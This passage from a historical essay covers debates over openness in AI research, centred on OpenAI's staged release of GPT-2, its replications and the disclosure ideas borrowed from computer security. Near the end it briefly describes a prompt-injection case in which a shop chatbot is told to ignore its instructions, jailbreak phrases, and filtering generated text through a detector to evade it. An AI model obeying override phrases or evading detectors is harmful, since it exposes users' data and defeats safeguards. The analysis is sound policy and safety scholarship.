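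The committee heard the boldest suggestion about openness when it visited Cambridge in November 2017. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that their colleagues were often naïve about how people might use their work, and that around one per cent of AI research, concerning applications with a high risk of misuse, should stay unpublished because the risks outweighed the benefits. The committee gave no basis for the figure, and its wording leaves unclear whether the one per cent refers to all AI research or only to research on risky applications. On either reading, nearly all research would still be published, much as in biotechnology. This was a firmer position than Brundage and colleagues took in their report, which appeared three months after the visit and so can't have been the source. The suggestion came from a neighbouring institute with some of the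 same people (Belfield was a fellow there).

The committee put the idea to two security experts. Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, agreed that researchers have a duty to make sure their results do not lend themselves to obvious misuse. But he preferred guidelines to fixed rules, and gave the example of 3D printing, which people can use to make illegal guns but has also led to major medical advances. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London took the same view. He pointed to "bug bounties", the rewards software companies pay people who report flaws privately.

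In the end the committee recommended that universities and research councils fund AI research only if applicants showed that they understood how others might misuse it and explained what they would do to prevent this. It did not recommend withholding anything.

This moves the check from the end of a project to the beginning, when it is easy to change course but hard to see where the work will lead. An applicant who wants to build synthetic voices for patients can foresee their use in fraud, but one who works on basic methods will probably write something vague. The requirement also would not have covered research that companies funded themselves, including most of the work at laboratories like OpenAI and DeepMind.

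The UK Government replied in June in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). The committee had asked for a condition that every applicant must meet before receiving funding. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees the research councils, agreed with the recommendation but did not promise any new condition. It said that its reviewers already assessed the ethics of proposals, that it used a more specific framework for responsible research where appropriate, and that these existing processes would take account of concerns about AI.

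### OpenAI's Charter

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of the principles it meant to follow. OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. The Charter does not specify what OpenAI would hold back or who would decide.

The 2018 report may have influenced the Charter, which appeared less than two months later. Three OpenAI employees had co-written the report. The day it was released, the three also published a post saying that AI researchers should consider adopting practices from computer security "in our own research", including red teaming, where people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

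But the Charter doesn't mention the report, and the idea was probably older. On its undated mission page, from its years as a small non-profit, OpenAI already anticipated formal processes for keeping some technologies private. The February 2018 post also describes two years of work on internal policies, which would have begun about a year before the Oxford workshop. So OpenAI's staff may have brought the idea to the report instead of taking it from there. The two documents have people and concerns in common, but that doesn't show which influenced the other.

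### What machine learning researchers thought in 2019

The proposals would work only if ordinary researchers gave up some openness. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed a large group of these researchers. One of those colleagues, Allan Dafoe, had also co-written the 2018 report.

Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, the team emailed 3,030 people who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. Of these, 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey. Most of the questions on openness were about whether laboratories should review risky work before publishing it and which parts of their research they must share.

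The team defined "pre-publication review" narrowly, as a discussion of at least an hour between the lead and senior authors about the ethics of publishing work with some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion could lead to a real decision, such as leaving out part of the research. Taking into account the time this would take researchers, 20 per cent of respondents strongly agreed and 39 per cent somewhat agreed that research institutions should do it.

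That 59 per cent majority favoured discussion before publication, but not necessarily secrecy, since a laboratory could hold the discussion every time and still release everything. The definition also doesn't require anyone from outside the project to take part. The scale had no neutral answer, so people with a weak opinion had to lean one way or choose "I don't know".

Each respondent rated the importance of sharing three items, picked at random from a list of seven, on a six-point scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". Of those asked about a high-level description of the methods, 84 per cent said it must be shared every time, compared with only 22 per cent for the trained model. Roughly 225 people at most rated each item, so either figure could be off by about five percentage points by chance, far less than the 62-point gap between them. Zhang and colleagues found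 no significant difference between academics and people in industry.

These answers fit the 2018 report's diagram of openness rather well. Researchers were most insistent on sharing the general description, which helps an unskilled attacker least, and least insistent on sharing the trained model, which helps such an attacker most. A laboratory that published its methods but withheld its model would therefore have offended fewer colleagues than one that withheld both. The other 78 per cent were not necessarily worried about misuse. Many may have been thinking of private data or company secrets, the objections that Pineau and colleagues heard that year. On average, respondents still wanted to encourage researchers to share their models.

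Respondents were not quite typical of those invited. Compared with a sample of non-respondents, more of them worked in universities (80 per cent against 68) and more were doctoral students (33 per cent against 20). People who care about ethics may also have been more willing to take the 17-minute survey, which a comparison of jobs and degrees wouldn't show. Support for review was higher among respondents who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority.

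The survey can't show whether the 2018 report changed anyone's mind. Nobody had asked the same questions before the report came out, and by the autumn of 2019 researchers had spent months arguing about GPT-2.

The team also asked whom researchers would trust to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, averaging above 2. Researchers trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than the other companies but less than the scientific bodies. Ovadya and Whittlestone had proposed that outside organisations manage common standards for release, and respondents would probably have preferred that to leaving the decision with each company. But Zhang and colleagues observed that the organisations researchers trusted most had only a small part in developing or managing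 AI.

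## GPT-2: withholding a language model in 2019

On 14 February 2019, almost exactly a year after the report, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and withheld most of it for fear of misuse. Shevlane knew of no earlier attempt to change how AI researchers share their work in response to its risks.

A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, one of the likely words is picked and added to the text, and the process repeats. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had liked. When given an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued with a biologist named Jorge Pérez, from the University of La Paz. It had learned from text alone what sort of name and employer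 would suit the setting.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It wrote reasonable text about half the time on popular topics such as Brexit, and could do badly on technical ones. But OpenAI could imagine people using it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake content, and automate spam and phishing. Phishing had also been a leading example in the 2018 report.

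### How OpenAI reached the decision

Three of the post's seven authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the 2018 report. Allan Dafoe and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who also co-wrote the report, commented on drafts of the post. In the post, OpenAI quoted its Charter and pointed to debates about publication in biotechnology and cybersecurity, but did not name the report.

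Shevlane held 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, most lasting about an hour. He spoke to OpenAI staff and to university and company researchers who had reacted to OpenAI's decisions, and he gave most of them pseudonyms. He met some at conferences and found others by sending bulk emails to conference paper authors. Most of the people he emailed never replied, and those who did were probably more interested in risk or publishing than their colleagues were. Some interviewees also seemed to treat him as a kind of journalist and became defensive. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what the people involved thought and did, but not of how many researchers agreed with them.

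One interviewee, who had co-written the 2018 report and worked at OpenAI, said that "for things like publication norms, talk is cheap", meaning that it was easier to call for the right norms than to work them out. So at least one co-author saw GPT-2 as a chance to act on the question the report had left open. OpenAI might still have withheld the model without the report, since its staff had been considering such restrictions for some time and also had more immediate worries.

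A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, described those worries. During 2018 the staff played with early versions of the model and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". People told Cameron not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating false stories about Theresa May and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted the samples for colleagues, noting which had come out on the first try, and the concern grew.

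OpenAI also thought it had little time. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related model and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and others expected Google to publish as usual, and wanted to frame the subject first. Cameron and a colleague told Shevlane that the decision was also partly symbolic. So OpenAI had at least two aims, to prevent misuse of GPT-2 and to set an example for later models, and people who argued about the decision often considered only one.

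### Nine months of partial releases

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text, and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It withheld the training data, the training code and the three larger versions. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, and the larger versions of GPT-2 wrote more coherent text. The licence asked people to use the model "responsibly" without defining the word, and Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce it.

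In February, OpenAI said only that it would discuss the strategy again in six months, and did not promise to release the rest. In May it released the second version and named the policy "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. OpenAI would release larger and larger versions over time and use the intervals to study what people did with each one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's technical report on the episode, describes the intervals as time for weighing risks and benefits as the models grew.

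| Release in 2019 | Parameters in early sources | Parameters in later sources | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 762 million | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.558 billion | 100% |

Early and later sources count the sizes slightly differently, but they refer to the same four models.

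In May, OpenAI listed what it had considered before moving to the next stage, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help that took, how soon others would build the same thing, and how much demand there was for good uses. It had no numerical threshold for the decision. It judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the second version, so withholding it would have achieved little.

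Alongside the staged releases, OpenAI gave selected outsiders early access to the larger models under an agreement that barred commercial use. By August it had named four partners: Cornell University, which studied whether people believed the model's output; the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, which studied use by extremists; the University of Oregon, which looked for bias; and the University of Texas at Austin, which worked on detection. This was close to the trusted sharing that Brundage and colleagues had described, although OpenAI alone chose who took part.

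Both arrangements depended on nobody leaking the larger files. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company let people use the model on a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

### The evidence OpenAI gathered

The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, first tested whether readers would mistake GPT-2's news stories for real ones. In one group, 72 per cent judged its articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better samples beforehand, as a propagandist presumably would, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI said in its post releasing the 774-million-parameter version that findings like this made it more cautious about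 releasing language models.

Later the Cornell team asked people to score the credibility of texts from the three larger versions. The averages were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI gave the small final gain of 0.19 points, from a model twice the size, as a reason to release the full version. This was reasonable, but the previous step had added 0.65 points, so by this measure most of the gain in credibility among the larger models had already become public in August with the 774-million model. The scores also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind or passed a story on.

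Middlebury's researchers showed that an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned the model, training it a little more on small, specialised collections of text, and produced versions that wrote propaganda for four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). This was a demonstration by experts, and they did not report finding any extremist group that had done it.

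OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output. This was discouraging, because OpenAI had estimated in August that a system in real use would need to be right between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent of the time. If people post a million genuine comments in a day, a detector that misclassifies 5 per cent of them wrongly flags 50,000 as machine-written, whereas one that misclassifies 0.1 per cent flags 1,000.

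An adversary could also make detection harder. OpenAI generated its samples by choosing each word from the few most likely options, so the text contained hardly any surprising words, a pattern that a detector can pick up on. Someone who chose words differently, or fine-tuned the model first, would leave fewer traces. OpenAI found that output from larger models was harder to recognise and expected the problem to get worse. It released its detector to help researchers, knowing that this would also help people who wanted to evade detection.

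By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It called this "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. Nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own computers. OpenAI also hadn't made the full version available during those months, so the finding is about equally consistent with the model being harmless and with the delay having worked.

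OpenAI's small policy team did most of this research with a handful of partners. Cameron recalled a colleague warning in April that they were "nowhere near where we need to be" for making good decisions. Staged release required a good deal of social science research, and OpenAI began the releases before most of it had been done.

### How other groups tested the delay

Withholding GPT-2 could only work until someone else released an equivalent. Shevlane puts the computing cost of replicating it at about $25,000 to $50,000, which was too much for most hobbyists but not for a company or a well-connected student. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

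The first well-known rival to GPT-2 was Grover. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI began work on it in April and finished in late May. They trained it on news articles so that a user could supply a headline and a web address and get a matching story, which made it easier to direct than GPT-2. In their tests, readers found propaganda written by Grover more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team built Grover for defensive purposes. They turned the same models into detectors and argued that a good generator of fake news was also the best tool for detecting it.

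Rowan Zellers, the Grover paper's lead author, thought OpenAI was wrong to keep the large GPT-2 models from researchers. His team withheld its largest Grover model at first, mainly to avoid annoying worried colleagues, but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Zellers vetted them by searching for their names online, a kind of check that Ovadya and Whittlestone had complained about. The team also published its training code, which OpenAI had not done. In September, with other large models available, it released the largest Grover model publicly.

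In June a German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would release it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent around 200 hours on the project, with no previous experience of that type of model or the software he used. Leahy admired hacker culture and had seen OpenAI's decision as corporate greed. He told Shevlane that the secrecy had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made it much more attractive to copy.

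Clark and two of the GPT-2 researchers called him the next day. Clark described how propagandists might use the model, with examples from Russia's campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried about misuse but still inclined to release his model. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself was probably not very harmful. The researcher was more concerned with whether laboratories would feel free to take their time over more dangerous systems later. That persuaded Leahy at once, because he did not want to become famous for breaking the norm, and he kept his model private. It later turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, so withholding it was a smaller loss to others than he had thought.

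Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released their replication of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI had noted that nobody had yet published a full-size model. It performed slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest. They had wanted to study OpenAI's model but had not got access to it. In their announcement, *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, they argued that determined attackers could get the model before anyone else did.

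The following month Salesforce released CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters. Users could tell it what style to write in, such as that of a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories. After February, critics had said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists, but CTRL was easier to steer. Salesforce consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, and presented this as a way of bringing wider values into the release decision. But according to Shevlane, the staff supplied a list of questions, Salesforce answered them in private, and nobody at the Partnership recommended release.

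All four projects used Google's cloud computing service, and Google supplied much of the computing free. Leahy had nearly given up because his free machines lacked the memory for so large a model, but the Google team asked what he was working on and then offered him a far bigger cluster. He estimated that the computing he used was worth about $43,000. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth. Gokaslan said they wasted most of it, because they trained ten versions and the first was the best. He thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. Google's team asked the two students to release their model quietly because Leahy's announcement had drawn too much attention.

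Gokaslan's explanation was commercial. Programmers have to tailor the code for a large model to a particular kind of chip, and for a while GPT-2 was much easier to train on Google's chips than on those of its rival Nvidia. Every paper that used a copy of GPT-2 therefore advertised Google's hardware. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had said little about firms that would profit from helping researchers get round limits on sharing.

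Other companies went along with OpenAI. Hugging Face, which strongly supported open source, trained its own version in the spring and held back the larger sizes until OpenAI released them. AI21 Labs thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but followed the schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought about it. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code without the weights, and Microsoft withheld an even larger model in early 2020. Cameron, an OpenAI employee, attributed Nvidia's choice to fear of bad publicity and Microsoft's to concern about generated text. But Cameron had reason to believe that OpenAI's example mattered, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind several such projects.

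Shevlane concludes that staged release was a partial success. He estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could download something similar to the full GPT-2. This roughly fits the release dates of Grover's training code, the Brown model and CTRL, which came out three and a half, six and seven months after OpenAI's announcement. So for at least the last two months of its schedule, OpenAI was withholding something that anyone could get elsewhere. It said in November that it had continued to give the field a test case of a complete staged release, but Cameron conceded that the other models had contributed to the decision to publish.

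### The argument over withholding

Many researchers doubted that GPT-2 was new enough to deserve special treatment. One joked on Twitter that it must be dangerous because it beat the previous record on a standard test by 0.8. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 17.48 on that test, and the previous record was 18.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The 0.8 improvement was one of the narrowest margins in OpenAI's results. On another test, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-2 reduced the perplexity from 99 to 8.6. It had no special training for either test.

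The complaint is still a strong one, because progress in the field usually comes in small steps and GPT-2 used familiar methods on a larger scale. A laboratory that wants to delay a capability has to find one that is both risky and not yet available, which Shevlane calls the identification problem. This leads it to focus on some dangers rather than others. Language models can also help a government sort through intercepted messages, but existing models could already do that nearly as well, so withholding GPT-2 would have made no clear difference. OpenAI concentrated on text generation because GPT-2 stood out most from existing models there.

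Others thought the announcement was hype. OpenAI had briefed journalists before most researchers could try the model, and it was about to start raising money from investors. Calling the model dangerously good also advertised it, and university researchers already felt that company laboratories took more than their share of credit. One researcher who approved of withholding the model still objected to how OpenAI had told the press. But OpenAI could hardly have warned the public without journalists, and it also wanted governments to hear the warning.

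Zellers made the most practical objection. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it," he told Shevlane, because researchers need to study a model to prepare for an adversary building one. The results from Grover partly supported his view. Its detectors worked well in the laboratory, but they would have protected people only if websites had paid to run them and readers had cared about the results. A doctoral student who also favoured open testing said that testing a public model may well show that it is dangerous, but "at that point, it's too late".

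OpenAI's partnerships were meant to get round this by giving a few trusted researchers access, but they were too small and too restrictive. Zellers said that OpenAI offered his group only a demonstration of one of the middle-sized models, without the weights or any way to change how it picked words, which was one of the things they needed to study. So the group built its own model. The Brown students had also wanted access at first. Tight control over research thus helped produce the copies that undid the delay, and Shevlane thinks a better way of giving outsiders access would have made staged release stronger. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that researchers would not fear losing it for publishing something unflattering.

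The critics' simplest argument was that withholding the model was pointless because others would copy it. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could do so in a month or two. OpenAI had itself written in February that some researchers could reproduce its results, and that it hoped only to limit their number and gain time for discussion. The professor was about right on the difficulty, but several groups that were able to release a copy chose not to, which one would not have expected from the technical difficulty alone.

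Researchers at Salesforce made a more theoretical argument in a paper that accompanied CTRL. They estimated that GPT-2 cost $250,000 to train, while fine-tuning a comparable model for a new task cost about $3. They argued that efforts at control should not centre on a model's makers, because anyone can turn a published model into something its makers never imagined. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap in cost. Robin argued that if training is expensive and adaptation is cheap, a laboratory has much influence only before release, and gives it up by posting the weights. Robin's argument seems stronger while few others can afford the training, but the Salesforce researchers are closer to the truth once many can.

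OpenAI's defenders mostly argued that the field should practise before it had to deal with a very dangerous model, not that GPT-2 was one. Cameron expected the effort to look like "a big joke" in 2019, but thought researchers who waited five years to change their habits would be too late. The finding that nobody seemed to be misusing GPT-2 does not undermine this argument. That is a strength, but also a reason for suspicion, because hardly any result from the trial could have counted against the argument. Practice also has drawbacks, and some researchers feared that the public would stop listening if experts kept raising alarms over models that turned out to be fairly harmless.

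### Clark's reassessment in 2024

Clark had led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and was at Anthropic when he returned to the subject. In *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2024) went through the predictions one by one and found that every misuse on the February list had since happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and with less serious effects than he and his colleagues had expected. They had not predicted that people would fill the internet with low-grade text to make money, which he considered probably the most disruptive use. Those people were responding to the way websites earn revenue and weren't malicious in the sense OpenAI had in mind.

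Clark thought the team had erred partly by asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, when few groups in the world had that much skill and money. Misuse spread when companies built chatbots and image generators that anyone could operate. The 2018 report's diagram of openness had placed code, trained models and tutorials at the end requiring the least skill. Clark thought downloadable weights were still too awkward for most people in 2019, and that a simple website made a bigger difference.

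Clark also conceded that OpenAI had not supported its warnings well enough. He thought its study of fake news articles had helped, but it had listed impersonation as a risk without running any experiments on it.

Clark suspected that if OpenAI had simply released GPT-2, fewer people would have built copies, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. What Leahy and the Brown students told Shevlane makes this plausible. But withholding didn't necessarily make the technology spread sooner. People have less reason to copy a model they can download, and an ordinary release would have made the full GPT-2 available to everyone on the first day instead of six months later. The reaction to withholding may have done more damage to the norm OpenAI wanted to establish, since some researchers came to see open release as a way to resist it.

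Clark's last doubt was about cost. He took a public estimate of $50,000 for training GPT-2 in 2019 and doubled it to be cautious. His figure for the same job in 2024, also after doubling, was $500, a two-hundredfold fall in five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the 2024 cost at only about $20. "You cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade, Clark wrote. This is a strong argument against any plan to keep a model of fixed ability out of circulation permanently. Falling costs matter less for OpenAI's plan, which was only to slow GPT-2's spread for some months.

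These doubts had made Clark warier of regulation in general. He now opposed some popular proposals, such as requiring a licence to develop AI, because governments rarely give back powers they have taken. He called policy a ratchet, an image Ovadya and Whittlestone had used in 2019 to argue for caution about releasing tools. He accepted that strong measures might become necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, but he doubted that anyone had properly assessed their drawbacks. He still fully supported one modest recommendation from the GPT-2 post, little noticed in 2019, that governments should systematically track what AI systems can do and how their use is spreading.

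## Which computer security practices carried over to AI

OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Critics of the release also drew on that field, where relying on secrecy for protection has a bad reputation. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noted this shared source in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and asked how well the borrowed ideas fit AI.

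Shevlane and Dafoe were close to the people whose proposals they were testing. Dafoe had co-written the 2018 report, and both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Brundage's former employer. They thanked Brundage and Clark for comments on their paper. The 2018 report had recommended that AI researchers adopt practices from computer security where they fit. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that one of these practices, publishing flaws, would often be a poor fit for AI.

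### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing a finding can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know which effect is larger. They considered only deliberate misuse. They left out other benefits of publishing, such as faster science and economic growth, so a paper that does badly in their analysis may still deserve publication.

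Attackers gain little from a paper if they would soon have worked out the knowledge themselves or got it from other criminals. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the related excuse that another laboratory will publish the same result next month. They thought researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every laboratory can point to the others and they all publish. That is a sensible way to choose a norm, but it helps a single laboratory less if its competitors have already decided to publish.

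Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Those who gain most from a publication are therefore skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Suppose a laboratory publishes a paper on a new way to clone voices. An intelligence agency with its own researchers may already have found the method, and a criminal who can't program couldn't use the paper, but a fraudster who programs well would benefit. Releasing the code or the trained model too would extend the benefit to less skilled fraudsters, as in the 2018 report's diagram of openness.

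Defenders, too, may already know what a paper tells them. They gain nothing from a warning about the one obvious way to misuse a technology, though a warning about a hidden flaw can be valuable. In AI, the defenders are often large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and are more likely than most attackers to make the discovery themselves, so publication may not help them much. Its value to defenders also depends on whether anyone will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and what it costs to get it to everyone who needs it.

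Nearly all of these points favor publishing software flaws, at least after the maker has had time to write a patch. A programmer can often write one within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely. The patch then reaches most users through automatic updates, or takes effect at once if the flaw is in a website. Criminals also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret does little good.

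Flaws in physical locks are much harder to fix after publication than flaws in software. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Blaze came from a field where publication usually leads to a quick repair, which is not true of locksmithing. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better shelter.

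Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI exploited weaknesses that, like flaws in locks, are harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2019, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and cannot be changed with an update. Warning people to trust voices less may also make them doubt genuine calls.

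Automatic detection is the usual answer to this problem, but a system that catches fake voices would have to listen to everyone's calls and would sometimes interrupt real ones. Attackers can also use a detector to discard the fakes it would catch. When the researchers who built Grover, a fake news generator, did this with their own detector, the remaining stories were harder to detect. The detector improved only after training on many of these harder stories.

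The two researchers tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often in AI than in computer security. They did not estimate the fraction, and they argued from examples that suit their case. Their argument is much more convincing for AI tools that deceive people than for those that find flaws in software, since finding such flaws leads to ordinary patches.

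### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a few criminals have found a flaw in an accounting program and use it to rob 20 firms a week. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the program's maker takes four weeks to write an update, and the researcher then publishes the flaw. Many more criminals learn about it and robberies jump to 200 a week, but the update installs itself on the firms' computers and the robberies stop after two weeks.

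Another hypothetical case involves a tool for imitating voices. A few criminals already use a similar tool to defraud 20 firms a week. A laboratory builds a better one, gives firms four weeks' notice and publishes it. Attempted frauds rise to 200 a week, as in the earlier example. There is no update to install, but firms teach their staff to ring back before paying anyone, which stops half of the attempts for the rest of the year.

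| Case (all numbers invented) | Firms robbed in a year without publication | Firms robbed in a year with publication |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 52 × 20 = 1,040 | (4 × 20) + (2 × 200) = 480 |
| Voice tool that criminals can't build | 52 × 20 = 1,040 | (4 × 20) + (48 × 100) = 4,880 |
| Voice tool that criminals build after 13 weeks, when firms are unprepared | (13 × 20) + (39 × 200) = 8,060 | 4,880 |
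| Voice tool that criminals build after 13 weeks, when firms have had a warning | (13 × 20) + (39 × 100) = 4,160 | 4,880 |

Publication more than halves the harm from the software flaw, but it more than quadruples the harm from the voice tool if criminals can't build the tool themselves. In that case, ringing back would have to stop 90 per cent of the frauds, instead of half, to keep publication from increasing the harm.

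The answer reverses if criminals can build the tool within three months and the firms are unprepared. It reverses again if the laboratory warns the firms but keeps the tool private. People who argued for releasing GPT-2 mostly had a case like the third row in mind, since they expected others to copy the model and thought defenders needed time with it. Their opponents hoped a warning would be enough. But a warning may help less than this example assumes if defenders need the tool to build a detector.

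### Full disclosure, firmer limits and new institutions

Some security researchers favour full disclosure, publishing a flaw in detail at once. They argue that criminals will find it anyway, that users can protect themselves only if they know about it, and that a company can ignore a private report more easily than a public one. The legal scholar Peter Swire made a more general argument in 2004, which Shevlane and Dafoe summarise. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers repair the ones they know about, so openness tends to help the defence. But an army has little to learn from outsiders about its minefields, so it gains nothing by publishing a map.

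Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, applied the case for openness to language models. He first criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released CTRL some months later, he accepted that they were dangerous but said this was a reason to publish, because researchers need the tools to guard against misuse. It is a little suspicious that he reached the same conclusion from opposite premises, but the second argument is better.

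Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two students who released a copy of GPT-2, objected to the length of OpenAI's nine-month delay, since security researchers often wait only about a month before they publish. They wait that long because the software company needs time to write a patch, but nobody knew how long people would need to get used to machine-written text, or whether they ever would. There was therefore no better basis for a one-month delay than for a nine-month one.

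Companies sometimes ignore private reports of flaws in AI systems, as they do with other software. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a team that told the makers of several commercial language systems about a flaw that attackers could exploit using invisible characters. The team received little response, and most of the makers did not fix the flaw at the time. Publicity might have made them act faster, but it can't do the same when the weakness is a general human habit, because there is no company to pressure.

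Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, also started from the lack of a patch and argued for much firmer limits. If no patch is possible, researchers can't delay publication until one is ready, and Hagendorff thought that in some areas they were ethically obliged not to publish the work, or not to do it at all. One of the paper's examples is software that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, which they can't practically change as they could a stolen password.

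Hagendorff would decide which findings belong in this class by asking how much harm they could do and how soon, how easily people could obtain them, how much skill misuse would require, and whether anyone would notice it. Some researchers had already withheld work in unexpected areas. The makers of Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, published only an outline of its algorithm to avoid damaging online poker.

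Hagendorff also rejected the argument that somebody else will do the research anyway, because restraint can spread by example and no discovery is certain to happen on schedule. The history of GPT-2 partly supports this. Several companies followed OpenAI's example, but two students who weren't persuaded were enough to make a copy public. Hagendorff accepted that limits on basic research would be misguided, because most machine learning is too general, and that even limits on narrow applications would restrict scientific freedom, which leaves fairly little to prohibit. Hagendorff concluded by asking for limits on how researchers share their findings but not on the pursuit of legitimate questions, a milder position than some of the paper's argument.

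Whittlestone and Ovadya were less interested in where to draw the line than in who would draw it. They thought that a field which wanted new publication norms would have to settle five things:

- what forms a release can take
- when to use each form
- what procedure leads to the decision
- who takes part in it
- who runs and pays for the whole arrangement

In 2019 OpenAI had worked out the first of these and part of the second, and it made the remaining decisions itself. Biology and computer security have institutions for those decisions. For example, specialist bodies sort microorganisms into risk classes so that each laboratory doesn't have to judge its own. OpenAI had taken the delay from computer security without the organisations that make it work, which partly explains why so many people thought OpenAI's motives were commercial.

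The same two researchers wanted AI specialists to study likely misuses together with experts in the threatened area, such as misinformation. They also asked for equally serious work on the harm secrecy does, and for laboratories and conferences to try different procedures and publish the results.

### Flaws in a model and dangerous capabilities

The comparison with computer security works much better for flaws that can be fixed than for other kinds of secret. Suppose someone discovers that a shop's chatbot will reveal other customers' addresses if a message tells it to ignore its instructions. The shop can remove the chatbot's access to those addresses, so coordinated disclosure works as it does for ordinary software.

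Coordinated disclosure gives the makers of a voice-cloning model no procedure for deciding whether to release it and to whom. A model that imitates people perfectly has no flaw to report, because it does what its makers intended, and the people at risk are strangers who may never have heard of it.

The 2018 report discussed the private reporting of flaws separately from the withholding of capabilities, placing the first under what AI could learn from computer security and the second under openness. It also noted that flaws in AI might not behave like other flaws. It raised the questions of what the equivalent of a patch would be, and whether private reports would be pointless if everyone should assume that AI systems are insecure.

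Jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, belong partly to both groups. If a certain phrase makes a chatbot explain how to prepare a poison, the phrase exposes a flaw in the chatbot's safeguards, but publishing it also gives readers a way to get the instructions, at least until the company blocks the phrase. Reporting the phrase privately makes sense, but the company may only be able to block that one and not the many others that work equally well.

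### Red teaming

AI developers adopted several computer security practices for finding and reporting flaws. The participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop had thought red teaming was clearly worth bringing into AI. In some exercises, a "blue team" tries to stop the red team's attack, so that both learn what a real attack might look like.

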